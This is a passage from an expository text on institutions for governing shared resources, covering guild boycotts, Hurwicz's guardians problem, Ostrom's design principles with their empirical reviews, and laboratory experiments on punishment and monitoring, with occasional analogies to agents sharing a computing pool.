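If one user leaves, a strong party may lose too little to care. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) studies this problem in medieval trade. A ruler who wanted foreign merchants to come could promise them protection, but once they had arrived he could rob them or let others do so. The merchants could rarely use force against him, so their main way to punish him was to stay away.

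Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out the full model. In it, a city taxes trade and pays to protect the merchants. Total trade grows with the number of merchants up to an efficient level, at which one more merchant would add nothing.

Suppose x merchants produce trade worth 200x − x² a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The city takes 10 percent of trade in tax and spends 5 percent on protection, so it keeps 500 a year. Its discount factor is 0.6, so losing 1 every year, starting next year, is equivalent to losing 1.5 now.

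If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 5. The merchant never returns, but total trade falls by only 1 a year, and the present value of the city's lost share is less than 0.1, so the city gains by cheating. If four friends leave with the merchant, trade falls by 25 a year, but the present value of the city's loss is still less than 2. Greif shows that with very many small merchants, the threat of leaving doesn't deter cheating for any fixed number of friends, because at the efficient level the last few merchants add almost nothing to trade.

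A guild that can announce a boycott changes the calculation. If all 100 merchants stay away, the city loses 500 a year, which is worth 750 now. Even if the guild discovers the abuse of a single merchant only one time in a hundred, the expected loss is 7.5, which is more than the 5 the city saves. In general, the boycott deters abuse if

c ≤ δ(τ − c) / (1 − δ)

where c is the cost of protection and τ is the tax, both as shares of trade. The city now compares its saving with the average value of a merchant's future trade instead of the value of the last merchant's.

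The condition also shows that a city has more to lose from a boycott when it keeps more of each year's tax. Merchants may therefore have to let a strong party earn a good profit so that they can threaten to take it away.

But each merchant has a reason to break the boycott. When few merchants are trading, each is valuable to the city, so the city's promise to protect them becomes believable. In the example, up to 50 merchants could trade safely without a guild, because losing one of them would cost the city more than it saved by cheating. If 50 merchants keep trading during the boycott, trade falls only to 7,500, a loss worth about 188 to the city. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected loss is only about 1.9, so cheating pays again. The guild may therefore need power over its own members as well as a way to spread news.

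The history of German merchants in Bruges illustrates the difference. After repeated abuses, they and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg in 1280, and Bruges agreed to better terms two years later. It then kept its word to the well-organized Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans. Greif attributes this to the German merchants' office in Bruges, which represented only those present in the city and could not punish anyone back home. In 1284, when merchants from Bremen refused to join a boycott of Norway, the other German towns shut them out of all their foreign trading offices. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time without the other foreign merchants, and the city respected the resulting agreements. When the Germans began another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne refused them, and Bruges came to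 terms in 1360.

The sequence fits the theory, although there were too few boycotts to separate the effect of discipline from that of the growing importance of German trade. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), however, reworked the model in their paper *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* and concluded that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not have to punish its members.

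The model also explains why a ruler might help merchants organize against him. Without a guild, only 50 merchants can safely come, and the city earns 375 a year. An effective guild raises that to 500. Greif points out that rulers granted foreign merchants the right to hold assemblies and courts and to elect their own consuls, which would be puzzling if guilds existed only to drive up prices. But a guild's power can outlast its usefulness. Once established, the Hansa, a league of German towns, crushed rival groups of traders whether or not the rivals were more efficient.

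### Agreement on what counts as a violation

Citizens who want to restrain a government often have no organization, such as a guild, to tell them when to act. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens would resist a violation together.

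Suppose a ruler takes 3 from each of two groups, farmers and weavers. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The farmers will resist if they think the weavers have more than a one in three chance of joining them, and the weavers reason the same way. Both groups may dislike what the ruler did and still do nothing, because neither is confident that the other regards it as a violation. The ruler can therefore get away with acts that people could interpret differently.

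A clear public limit, such as a maximum tax rate, makes the two groups more likely to agree on whether an act is a violation and lets each group predict the other's judgment. It works like the public signals in repeated games, except that here the uncertainty is about what an act means, even though everyone may have seen it. If all the agents in the pool can read the log, "No agent may draw more than ten units an hour" is a clearer limit than "No agent may make excessive use of the pool", because agents may disagree about what counts as excessive.

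Medieval merchants faced the same difficulty because agreements were often ambiguous and news travelled slowly. Greif describes an alliance of Flemish wool buyers that in 1261 appointed one man in each member city to judge complaints against English sellers. A seller who cheated one member and refused to make amends would lose the whole alliance's trade. The settlement that ended the boycott of Bruges in 1360 listed the merchants' privileges in great detail to prevent one-sided interpretations.

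A shared test is not always enough, because a ruler can treat the groups differently. If he takes 3 from the weavers and gives 1 to the farmers, the farmers give up 2 by resisting, 1 for the lost gift and 1 for the cost of resistance. They gain from helping the weavers only if they expect to need the same help later. If refusing would leave them losing 3 in every later round, they should resist for any δ of at least 0.4. If the ruler could convince them that he would never take from them, they would have no reason to resist. Weingast describes such asymmetries as difficult to resolve without some central way of coordinating.

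### Who guards the guardians?

Guilds, judges and monitors have interests of their own. Greif sets this problem aside by treating the guild as an automaton that announces boycotts, and he notes that a fuller account would have to explain how merchants control the guild's officers. Bruges, for example, could defeat the arrangement by bribing an officer to keep quiet about an abuse.

Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which also contains the illegal moves that players could make. An institution can be unstable even if nobody gains by switching to another legal move, because someone may still gain from an illegal one, such as bribing the monitor. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones.

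This seems to require a second guard to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on without end. Hurwicz gives several reasons why the chain can stop.

Some rules can be enforced without a guard present. His example is a device in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. The scheduler in the computing pool also enforces its rules automatically, although someone must still monitor whoever can edit it.

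Some people will not take bribes and have the power or standing to restrain those who would. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. He admits that they may be rare.

Oversight can also be circular, with inspectors protecting voters and voters indirectly overseeing the inspectors. If corrupt inspectors answer to corrupt supervisors, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a reason to control the inspectors. Officials' ambition can also help control corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage up to their superiors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

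In the simplest circle of guards, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if watching ensures honesty, which is a strong condition. Suppose the treasure is worth 90 and each guard's job is worth 80 more than the alternative. A guard who expects a colleague to report a theft half the time will not steal a third of the treasure, because the expected loss of 0.5 × 80 = 40 is more than the gain of 30. But if all three guards steal together, nobody is left to report them. The circle therefore needs at least one member the others can't bribe, or outsiders such as voters.

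Hurwicz shows that the regress can end, and he supports his argument with everyday observation rather than systematic evidence. He also mentions Prohibition in the United States as a law that nobody managed to enforce effectively. If C is the enforcer in the computing pool, the owners could let any two of the other agents suspend it, but A and B could then suspend C whenever both wanted to break the rule.

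### When one large user provides the good alone

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that inequality can also help a group secure a common good. In what Olson called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the good that this member would provide it even without help from the others.

Suppose a reliable log for the computing pool costs 30 and is worth 100 to the four owners together. If they share the benefit equally, each gains 25, and none will buy the log alone. If A's owner uses 40 percent of the capacity, it gains 40 and buys the log even if nobody else contributes. The smaller users then benefit at that owner's expense, which Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small.

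A large user will still provide too little. If improving the log would cost another 30 and bring the group another 60, A's owner would gain only 24 and would not pay for it.

Olson's reasoning applies less neatly to restraint than to paying for a log. Suppose each unit drawn beyond the sustainable level is worth 1 to the agent that takes it but reduces the value of the group's later use by 2, with that loss divided in proportion to each agent's share of the pool. An agent with a quarter of the pool loses 0.5 and takes the unit, while an agent with 60 percent loses 1.2 and holds back. The smaller agents continue to overdraw, so the reserve survives only if the large agent can offset their extra draws by taking less itself.

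The effect of inequality therefore depends on what the agents have unequal amounts of. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) distinguishes inequality in wealth, the benefits users get from managing the resource, the sacrifices they make for it, their location and their outside opportunities. An agent with a large stake in the resource's future is more likely to accept limits, because it bears more of the damage and has more reason to pay for upkeep. A good outside option makes the agent less likely to accept them, because it limits how severe sanctions can be and makes the resource's future matter less. For example, A's 60 percent share gives it much less reason to hold back if its owner can rent capacity elsewhere as soon as the pool fails.

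An advantage in position harms the group when its holder needs nothing from the others, as happened with the upstream farmers after the donor built the headworks. The power to punish can help a group enforce its rules, but only if something also restrains the agent that holds it. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied such differences in power in *Bosses and Kings*, using laboratory games.

In a privileged group, unequal payment can also lead to unequal control. If A's owner alone pays for the log, that owner may control what it records about A. The other owners may therefore do better to pay part of the cost in return for shared control, even when A's owner would have paid all of it.

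## Field studies of human commons

By the 1980s, researchers had described many communities that shared a fishery, forest, pasture or canal. Some had kept the resource productive for generations and others had ruined it, but the case studies together did not explain why. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University began compiling the studies in a database. For each community they recorded what the resource was like, who used it, which rules and organizations governed it, how much people took and what condition the resource was in.

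Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues wanted to know which rules worked best. According to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), the long-surviving systems shared some attributes, but not particular rules, so Ostrom turned to more general features of how communities made and enforced their rules. In *Governing the Commons* she compared long-lived cases, such as the alpine pastures of the Swiss village of Törbel and the huertas (irrigated farmland) around Valencia and other Spanish cities, with failures such as fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. From this comparison she drew eight "design principles", which describe what the lasting institutions had in common but are not a list that their users had worked from.

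### The eight principles

The first principle is clear boundaries around both the resource and the group with a right to use it. Users have little reason to hold back if strangers can take whatever they leave. In many inshore fisheries, villagers limit fishing mainly by keeping outsiders off their fishing grounds. Excluding outsiders also makes monitoring easier, because a watcher can recognize a violation by seeing an unfamiliar boat, without knowing how much it has caught.

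The second principle is that rules fit local conditions and users receive benefits in proportion to what they contribute. A family in Törbel could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter with its own hay, and neighbours could check this by counting the animals. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, members of irrigation communities called acequias receive water and owe duties to the system in proportion to the land they own. When water is scarce, the acequias change the rule so that every member has enough to survive.

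Under the third principle, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Local groups of farmers in Japan's Nishikanbara irrigation district revise their own day-to-day rules. Farmers are likely to be the first to notice when a rule no longer suits their fields, and a vote gives those poorly placed on the canal some influence over how the group shares the water.

The fourth principle is that the monitors who actively check the resource and its users should be users themselves or answer to them. Farmers in one Peruvian system water one block of neighbouring fields at a time, so everyone nearby can see who is irrigating. Where users need guards, it matters who controls them. Gautam and Shivakoti compared two forests in the Middle Hills of Nepal. The households around Jylachitti forest paid two guards and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards,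 and users had no part in supervising them. Overcutting was becoming a problem there by the end of the study.

Graduated sanctions, the fifth principle, start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. They limit the harm from a false alarm and avoid driving out someone who made one mistake. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had graduated penalties for breaking forest rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

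The sixth principle is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Farmers in Valencia take theirs to a water court of fellow irrigators, which meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. Such a court helps when users disagree about what happened or what a rule means. At Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishers and newcomers had no workable way to resolve their conflict over access, and the conflict ended in the shooting of four people in 1999.

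The seventh principle is that outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. The municipality of Dhulikhel banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had traditionally gathered, and compliance was very low. Dhulikhel differed from Jylachitti in at least two ways, the ban and the arrangements for the guards, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the damage each caused.

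The eighth principle applies to larger systems, where small organizations are part of bigger ones. Many traditional irrigation systems have one organization for each branch of the canal and another for all the branches together. Farmers can watch their own branch closely, while the higher organization deals with a branch that takes too much water from the next.

### How well the principles predict success

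Cox and his co-authors collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that tested the principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. They coded a case as a success if it reported good long-term management of the resource and as a failure if collective management had clearly broken down. They also recorded whether each principle was present or absent, and left the entry blank if the original author had not said. The percentages below come from their counts.

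| Principle | Cases with data | Success rate where present | Success rate where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around users | 63 | 79% | 8% |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 42 | 71% | 36% |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 92% | 10% |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 49 | 74% | 27% |
| 4. Active monitors | 63 | 76% | 14% |
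| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 96% | 20% |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 36 | 65% | 25% |
| 6. Cheap, local dispute resolution | 42 | 76% | 25% |
| 7. Freedom to organize | 51 | 68% | 30% |
| 8. Nested organizations | 51 | 68% | 36% |

Every principle is associated with a higher rate of success. These associations are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, except for nesting, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. Some of the groups are very small, however, and the zero in the table is based on five cases.

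Monitoring seems to work much better when monitors are accountable. Of the 42 cases with active monitors, 10 failed, compared with only one of the 28 whose monitors were users or answered to them. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker, since 4 of the 17 successful cases with data did not use them. Some critics think that close-knit communities don't need them. Frances Cleaver found that people in the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe would rather spend time negotiating a consensus over water than impose penalties, and that they already cooperated through families, churches and savings clubs.

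None of these figures shows that a principle caused the success. Studies of paid forest guards in India illustrate how hard cause is to establish. Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in the Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition where villages hired a guard for more months of the year. Agrawal and Chhatre later examined 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. A positive or negative correlation between guards and forest condition can therefore mislead a designer about the effect of guards.

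The coding could also favour the principles, because a researcher who has read Ostrom may look for them in successful cases and report them there. Cox and colleagues partly answer this worry by scoring each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, slightly above the 3.60 average of the 60 that tested them openly. Purely theoretical studies were the most critical, averaging 2.33, which led the reviewers to describe the sharpest criticism as abstract rather than empirical. That description is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because many of the theorists object to what case studies leave out.

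The selection of cases is harder to correct. The review includes many failures, but it covers only communities that somebody chose to study and write up. A commons that collapsed in its second year is unlikely to be among them. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, identified the performance of young institutions as a gap in earlier reviews.

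Cox and his co-authors left five principles unchanged and split the other three. The table shows the parts of the first two. They divided monitoring into watching what users take and contribute, and watching the condition of the resource, with accountable monitors for both. A stock assessment, like the level of the computing pool, does not show who broke the rules, but it still seems to help. In a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, the two that assessed their stocks appeared to be more sustainable.

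### Combinations of principles

Lasting institutions tend to have many of the principles at once, so testing each principle separately can credit one with the effect of another. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases, all irrigation systems, fisheries or forests. Under their stricter standard, a case succeeded only if the resource had not deteriorated and its users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. Of the 69 cases, 39 succeeded. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, counting the parts of divided principles separately, and unsuccessful cases had 4.3.

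The researchers then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding the smallest sets of conditions that go with an outcome, with each condition recorded as present or absent in each case. The method requires complete information, which was available for only 27 cases. In those cases, no principle was enough by itself, but four combinations of principles led to success. Most of these combinations included clear resource boundaries, benefits in proportion to contributions, accountable monitors and dispute resolution, along with five or six of the remaining principles.

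Failure was associated with the absence of four principles across all three types of resource: rules that fit local conditions, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and graduated sanctions. Graduated sanctions thus look more important here than in the earlier review, but the evidence on them is thin because the original studies contained no usable information about sanctions for 21 of the 69 cases, including 12 of the 20 fisheries.

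Other principles seemed to matter more for some resources than for others. Monitoring was important in irrigation, where a farmer at the end of a canal can look upstream to see why no water is arriving. Boats spread across the open sea are much harder to watch, and fisheries depended more on clear rules about who could fish. Across the whole set, fisheries also appeared to succeed with fewer principles. This may be an effect of the missing information, because success required all 11 principles in the fisheries with complete records.

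Eleven conditions can combine in 2,048 ways, so 27 cases leave nearly all the combinations unobserved. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, first treating every principle with missing data as absent and then treating it as present. The results varied enough that they warned against recommending a general recipe even for one type of resource. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom also argued that institutional rules have to fit their social and ecological setting and that "one size fits all" policies are ineffective.

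### Randomized trials of monitoring

Troubled communities hire guards and well-organized ones choose to monitor, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of monitoring. A randomized experiment can deal with this problem. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson et al., 2021) reports coordinated randomized trials in six countries. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 communities chosen at random and compared them with 347 others.

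| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without | Main measure of resource use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
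| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

According to Purohit's policy brief on the trials for the research network EGAP, outside organizations, usually charities, held workshops everywhere except in China. People received training and payment to monitor the resource and report on it for at least a year, often using technology such as water-level sensors. Residents then learned of the findings through fliers, posters or meetings. In five of the six countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter.

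Across the six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. Slough and colleagues describe all these effects as modest. The reductions were largest where overuse had been most severe. Monitoring did not consistently change whether people disapproved of harming the resource or were willing to help protect it. This measure rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

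The trials are the best evidence that monitoring itself changes behaviour, and that outsiders can introduce it. They tested only one of the eight principles, and sanctions were not among the programmes' shared elements. The principles may work mainly in combination, as the case comparisons suggest, which would explain the modest effect, but the trials did not test this. They also ran for only 12 to 15 months, whereas the Törbel case spans centuries.

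Individual trials show where monitoring can go wrong. In Brazil, few communities took up groundwater monitoring, and activity fell further during the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that uptake was less likely where the community or its leaders found it hard to coordinate. The sensors also did not work in some villages, and groundwater is hard to measure. In forests, people may respond to monitoring by cutting trees somewhere else. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023) report strong evidence of such displacement in *The Commons*, a review of the field, citing the Uganda trial. An evaluator who measured only the monitored forest would overstate the benefit.

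Monitoring can also work by informing an outside enforcer. Residents who know that a factory is polluting their river may be unable to stop it themselves. In *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China*, Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021) attribute the drop in pollution to how residents' monitoring supported government action and oversight.

*Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports a separate trial in Namibia of a four-year programme that went well beyond monitoring by helping communities manage shared rangeland and cattle. The programme produced large, lasting improvements on eight of thirteen social and behavioural measures, but it had no effect or a negative effect on land condition, cattle productivity and household finances. A designer who measured only cooperation would therefore have judged it a success. The researchers suggest that the communities could not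 control grazing well enough for better management to bring material benefits.

The evidence has improved over the past decade or so. Bowler et al. (2012), in *Global and local benefits of community forest management*, judged the evidence on community forestry to be very weak because few studies had a rigorous design. *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025), a brief from the evaluation organization 3ie, reports on a later review of programmes that decentralize land management and monitoring, grant land rights or create protected areas. The review found consistent evidence that all three can lead people to use land sustainably, at least in the short term, and can raise productivity and incomes.

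### Canals in Nepal

Randomized trials provide little evidence on unequal positions, because nobody can randomly assign farmers to the head or tail of an existing canal. The main field evidence comes from comparisons of irrigation systems in Nepal, which Ostrom and Gardner used to examine their argument that upstream farmers share water when they need downstream farmers' labour. Some canals with permanent headworks, which need less maintenance labour, perform worse, which is consistent with that argument.

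Nepal's canals differed in more than their headworks, however. Donors and governments chose which canals to rebuild, and a project could change a canal's management as well as its construction. Poor performance after rebuilding could come from the loss of bargaining power, from officials who knew less about the canal than its farmers did, or from difficult site conditions that had attracted the project. Tang and Ostrom also describe three decades of large, technically sophisticated irrigation projects across developing countries whose plans looked outstanding but which often cost more and delivered less than planned. Like many others, they recommended involving farmers in daily management. The bargaining argument implies that this may not be enough for farmers at the tail, because they could take part in every meeting without gaining anything to withhold.

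### Politics, exclusion and elite capture

Critics have objected from the start that the principles neglect politics and justice. A community can formally satisfy the third principle while a few powerful members make the decisions. When those members also direct the benefits to themselves, researchers call it elite capture. Formal membership is a poor safeguard. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, all residents belonged to the assembly that was supposed to manage their grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective and management failed.

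Agrawal and colleagues find that inequality within and between groups generally harms the management of commons, and that ethnic divisions may make elite capture easier. They also describe a persistent gender inequality in which men often control the resource, while women have less access to it and face harsher penalties. In some places men hold the formal rights to pasture and livestock while women do the maintenance. This arrangement breaks the principle that benefits should match contributions, but a study that measured only the pasture's condition could count it as a success.

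Spending that everyone can see may make capture harder. Dan Klooster compared seven communities that had managed logging successfully and found that all seven tried to reinvest the proceeds fairly, for example in wages for replanting and in road maintenance. The comparison included no unsuccessful communities, so it cannot show that this spending caused the success.

The first principle raises a problem because a boundary that protects the users also shuts other people out. In the Sahel, herders move with the rain, and neighbouring groups manage overlapping zones together and negotiate access to other areas as the need arises. A fixed list of members would cut some herders off from grazing in a dry year. Critics who cite such cases want boundaries that users can renegotiate, not land open to everyone.

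Ostrom accepted that many other factors mattered and developed a broader framework with scores of variables, covering the resource, its users and their surroundings. This answered the criticism that she had neglected those factors, but it gave up the short list that had made the principles useful. Agrawal and his co-authors note that results have since become hard to combine, because studies differ in what they measure and how they define it. They also criticize the field's attention to stability, since an institution can last a long time while dividing the benefits unfairly.

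### Larger groups and outside markets

Most of Ostrom's cases were small communities whose members expected to go on living together. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton argued that this was the real source of their success. In their view, people who are vulnerable to one another can create and maintain many kinds of rules, and the design principles result from this ability. The monitoring trials are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, because monitoring had an effect even where outsiders introduced it. But the trials also took place in existing communities, so they cannot show whether monitoring would work among strangers.

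Cox and his co-authors did not analyze systems larger than a community, and they say they cannot settle whether the principles apply to larger ones. They think the principles on proportional benefits, dispute resolution, nesting and participation in making rules could plausibly apply. Larger commons usually involve governments as well as users. For example, a government may own a forest that villagers manage, with each contributing skills the other lacks.

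Even a small community may lose influence over its members as they gain ties to the outside. Pranab Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation in those with closer links to towns and markets. A farmer who can earn a living in town has a better outside option. Markets can also make overuse more profitable. In Papua New Guinea, Cinner and McClanahan found signs that communities close to markets had overfished the most valuable reef species.

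## Laboratory experiments with people

Laboratory experiments can separate rules that usually occur together in the field. Researchers can let one group talk and another group impose fines, and keep everything else the same. They pay volunteers according to their choices in the experiment, so overusing the shared resource earns real money.

### Talking and fining

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) made this comparison in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. In one version of their game, each of eight students received 25 tokens a round. A token earned 5 cents in a safe investment. A student could instead put it into a shared investment that worked like a fishery, where every extra token made the others less productive. If the group put in X tokens altogether, the shared investment returned

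23X − 0.25X² cents

and each student received a part of this in proportion to the tokens he or she had put in.

The group earns most when it puts in 36 tokens, because the 37th would add less than the 5 cents it could earn elsewhere. A self-interested student keeps adding tokens past that point, because the other seven bear much of the loss. If all eight reason this way, each puts in 8 tokens, or 64 in total. The group's profit over the safe investment then falls from 324 cents a round to 128, about 40 percent of the maximum.

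Groups of students who could neither talk nor fine one another earned 21 percent of the maximum profit. When students could pay a fee to fine one another, profit rose to 37 percent before subtracting fees and fines, but was only 9 percent after. A single conversation without fines raised profit to 55 percent, and repeated conversations raised it to 73 percent. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt fines earned the most, 93 percent before subtracting fees and fines and 90 percent after.

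If players care only about money, talking should change nothing, because nobody can enforce a promise. Talking probably helped partly because the students could agree on a limit, so everyone knew what counted as a breach. Without an agreement, one student may fine another for an investment that the other considers fair. The result for groups that chose to use fines is harder to interpret, because those groups may already have been more inclined to cooperate.

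### Moving to a group that punishes

People may still avoid a group in which others can punish them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in a 2006 experiment with 84 people in seven groups of 12. Each group played 30 rounds of a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund instead of how much to take from a shared resource.

At the start of each round, every player chose between two institutions, one with sanctions and one without. Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the players who had chosen the same institution. In a group of 12, each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.13 to its contributor. Players in the sanctioning institution then saw what each member had contributed and could spend a token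 to give another member one token or take three away.

In the first round, only 37 percent of players chose the sanctioning institution, and they earned less than the others, 39 tokens against 44. By the last round, 93 percent had chosen it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few players who remained outside contributed 3.2 and earned 42.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries and reported the results in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The results from five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, most players also chose the sanctioning institution, but its members did not earn reliably more in the last round. In Oxford, 64 percent chose it, compared with 97 percent in Zurich.

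In every laboratory, members of the sanctioning institution at first earned less than players in the other institution. They usually began to earn more only after about five rounds, and in Valencia it took about ten. If players had been able to choose only once, after seeing the early results, many might have picked the institution that was worse for them in the long run. But they could easily correct a mistake, because moving was free and they could see the average earnings in both institutions before each choice.

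The final difference in earnings does not measure the effect of sanctions alone, because players chose their own groups, and those who wanted to free-ride had a reason to stay where nobody could punish them. The experiment is better evidence that people come to accept sanctions when they see them work. Players also had perfect information about who had contributed, which makes sanctions work unusually well.

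### Punishing on unreliable evidence

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, gave players unreliable information about one another's contributions. Players kept punishing even when the information was poor. With enough noise, punishment could not establish high contributions, and it left groups worse off than groups that could not punish.

The games in that study were short, so the benefits of punishment might not have had time to appear. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) independently ran a longer game of 50 rounds with 339 students in Australia, reported in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. Students played in fixed groups of three. Each round, a student either kept 20 points or contributed them, and a contribution gave each of the three members 10 points. If everyone contributed, each earned 30 points, but any student could earn 10 more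 by keeping their points.

In half of the conditions, the public record had a 10 percent chance of showing a student who had contributed as having given nothing. It was always right about students who had kept their points. Some groups could not punish. In groups with regular punishment, a student could spend up to five points to punish each of the others, and each point spent took three from the target. Strong punishment took six points from the target for each point spent and could push earnings for the round below zero.

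| Public record | Punishment | Students | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 57 | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| Accurate | Regular | 57 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | Strong | 54 | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| Some false alarms | None | 57 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Some false alarms | Regular | 60 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Some false alarms | Strong | 54 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With false alarms, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but students still earned about 13 percent less than without punishment. Strong punishment raised contributions enough to cover its cost, so earnings were about the same as with no punishment. The evidence that regular punishment lowered earnings is not conclusive. The difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison of group averages, but there was a significant loss in a regression that used every round.

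The deterrence condition shows why the regular version did so badly. A student who held back always set off an alarm, meaning a record of no contribution (p = 1), and a student who contributed did so one time in ten (q = 0.1). A penalty of about 11 points for each alarm would therefore have removed the gain from holding back. Two students could together take up to 30 points from the third, but they took only about 6.7 on average after an alarm, and about 1.2 after a good record. A student who contributed could therefore expect to lose about 1.8 points, and one who held back about 6.7. The difference was roughly 5 points, half of what a student gained by holding back.

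Strong punishment widened the difference to about 7.6 points. That is still less than 10, so the penalties alone cannot explain why contributions were so high. Students may also have feared that the others would stop contributing.

Students who contributed but were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker when a wrong record had caused the punishment, perhaps because these students understood why it had happened, but it did not disappear. The models in which an honest agent tolerates occasional false alarms leave this reaction out.

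Inaccurate records cannot explain all the misplaced punishment. Some students punished contributors even when the record was accurate, and they did so in the first round, when there was no earlier offence to avenge. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and better monitoring alone would not remove it.

### Who should decide on a punishment?

Requiring several people to agree is one way to reduce antisocial punishment. A later study, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), compared groups whose members punished individually with groups that decided by majority vote. Voting led to more cooperation and higher average earnings, whether the records were accurate or noisy. Voting seemed to work mainly by curbing antisocial punishment, so that punishment depended more closely on what members had contributed. In experiments by the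 economist Ernst Fehr and a co-author, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on punishment.

*Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016) let people move between institutions when their information about others was right 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time. With perfect information, a central authority did no better than punishment by peers. As the information worsened, peer punishment became less popular, and many people gave up their own power to punish and moved to a central authority, provided that it rarely punished cooperators.

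In the deterrence condition, doubling the probability of a sanction has the same effect on the expected loss as doubling its size. People may not respond to the two in the same way. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which one player could take from another and a third party could punish on uncertain evidence. The likelihood of punishment strongly influenced potential violators, while its size did not. The third parties responded to the quality of the evidence but not to how much harm the violator had done. Sousa (2010) likewise found that a sanction did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

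The results on penalty size conflict, however, because strong punishment did raise contributions in the 50-round game. Ambrus and Greiner's students had many rounds to learn from severe penalties. Either way, these experiments give little support to a designer who relies on a huge fine that is almost never imposed.

### Bosses and kings

In all of these games, the players had equal power. Cox and colleagues varied the players' power in games with 280 undergraduates at two American universities. The students played in anonymous groups of four and each made a single decision, and 144 of them shared a common pool.

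The pool started at $120. A player could take money out in steps of $3, but $3 in the pool became only $1 in the player's pocket. Whatever was left at the end, the four players shared equally. If player i takes zᵢ and the group takes Z in total, player i earns

zᵢ/3 + (120 − Z)/4

A player who leaves $3 in the pool gets back a quarter of it, or $0.75. Taking it earns the player $1.00 instead, a gain of $0.25, but the other three players lose $0.75 each, so the group is $2 worse off. If nobody takes anything, each player earns $30. If each player takes $30, the pool is empty and each earns $10.

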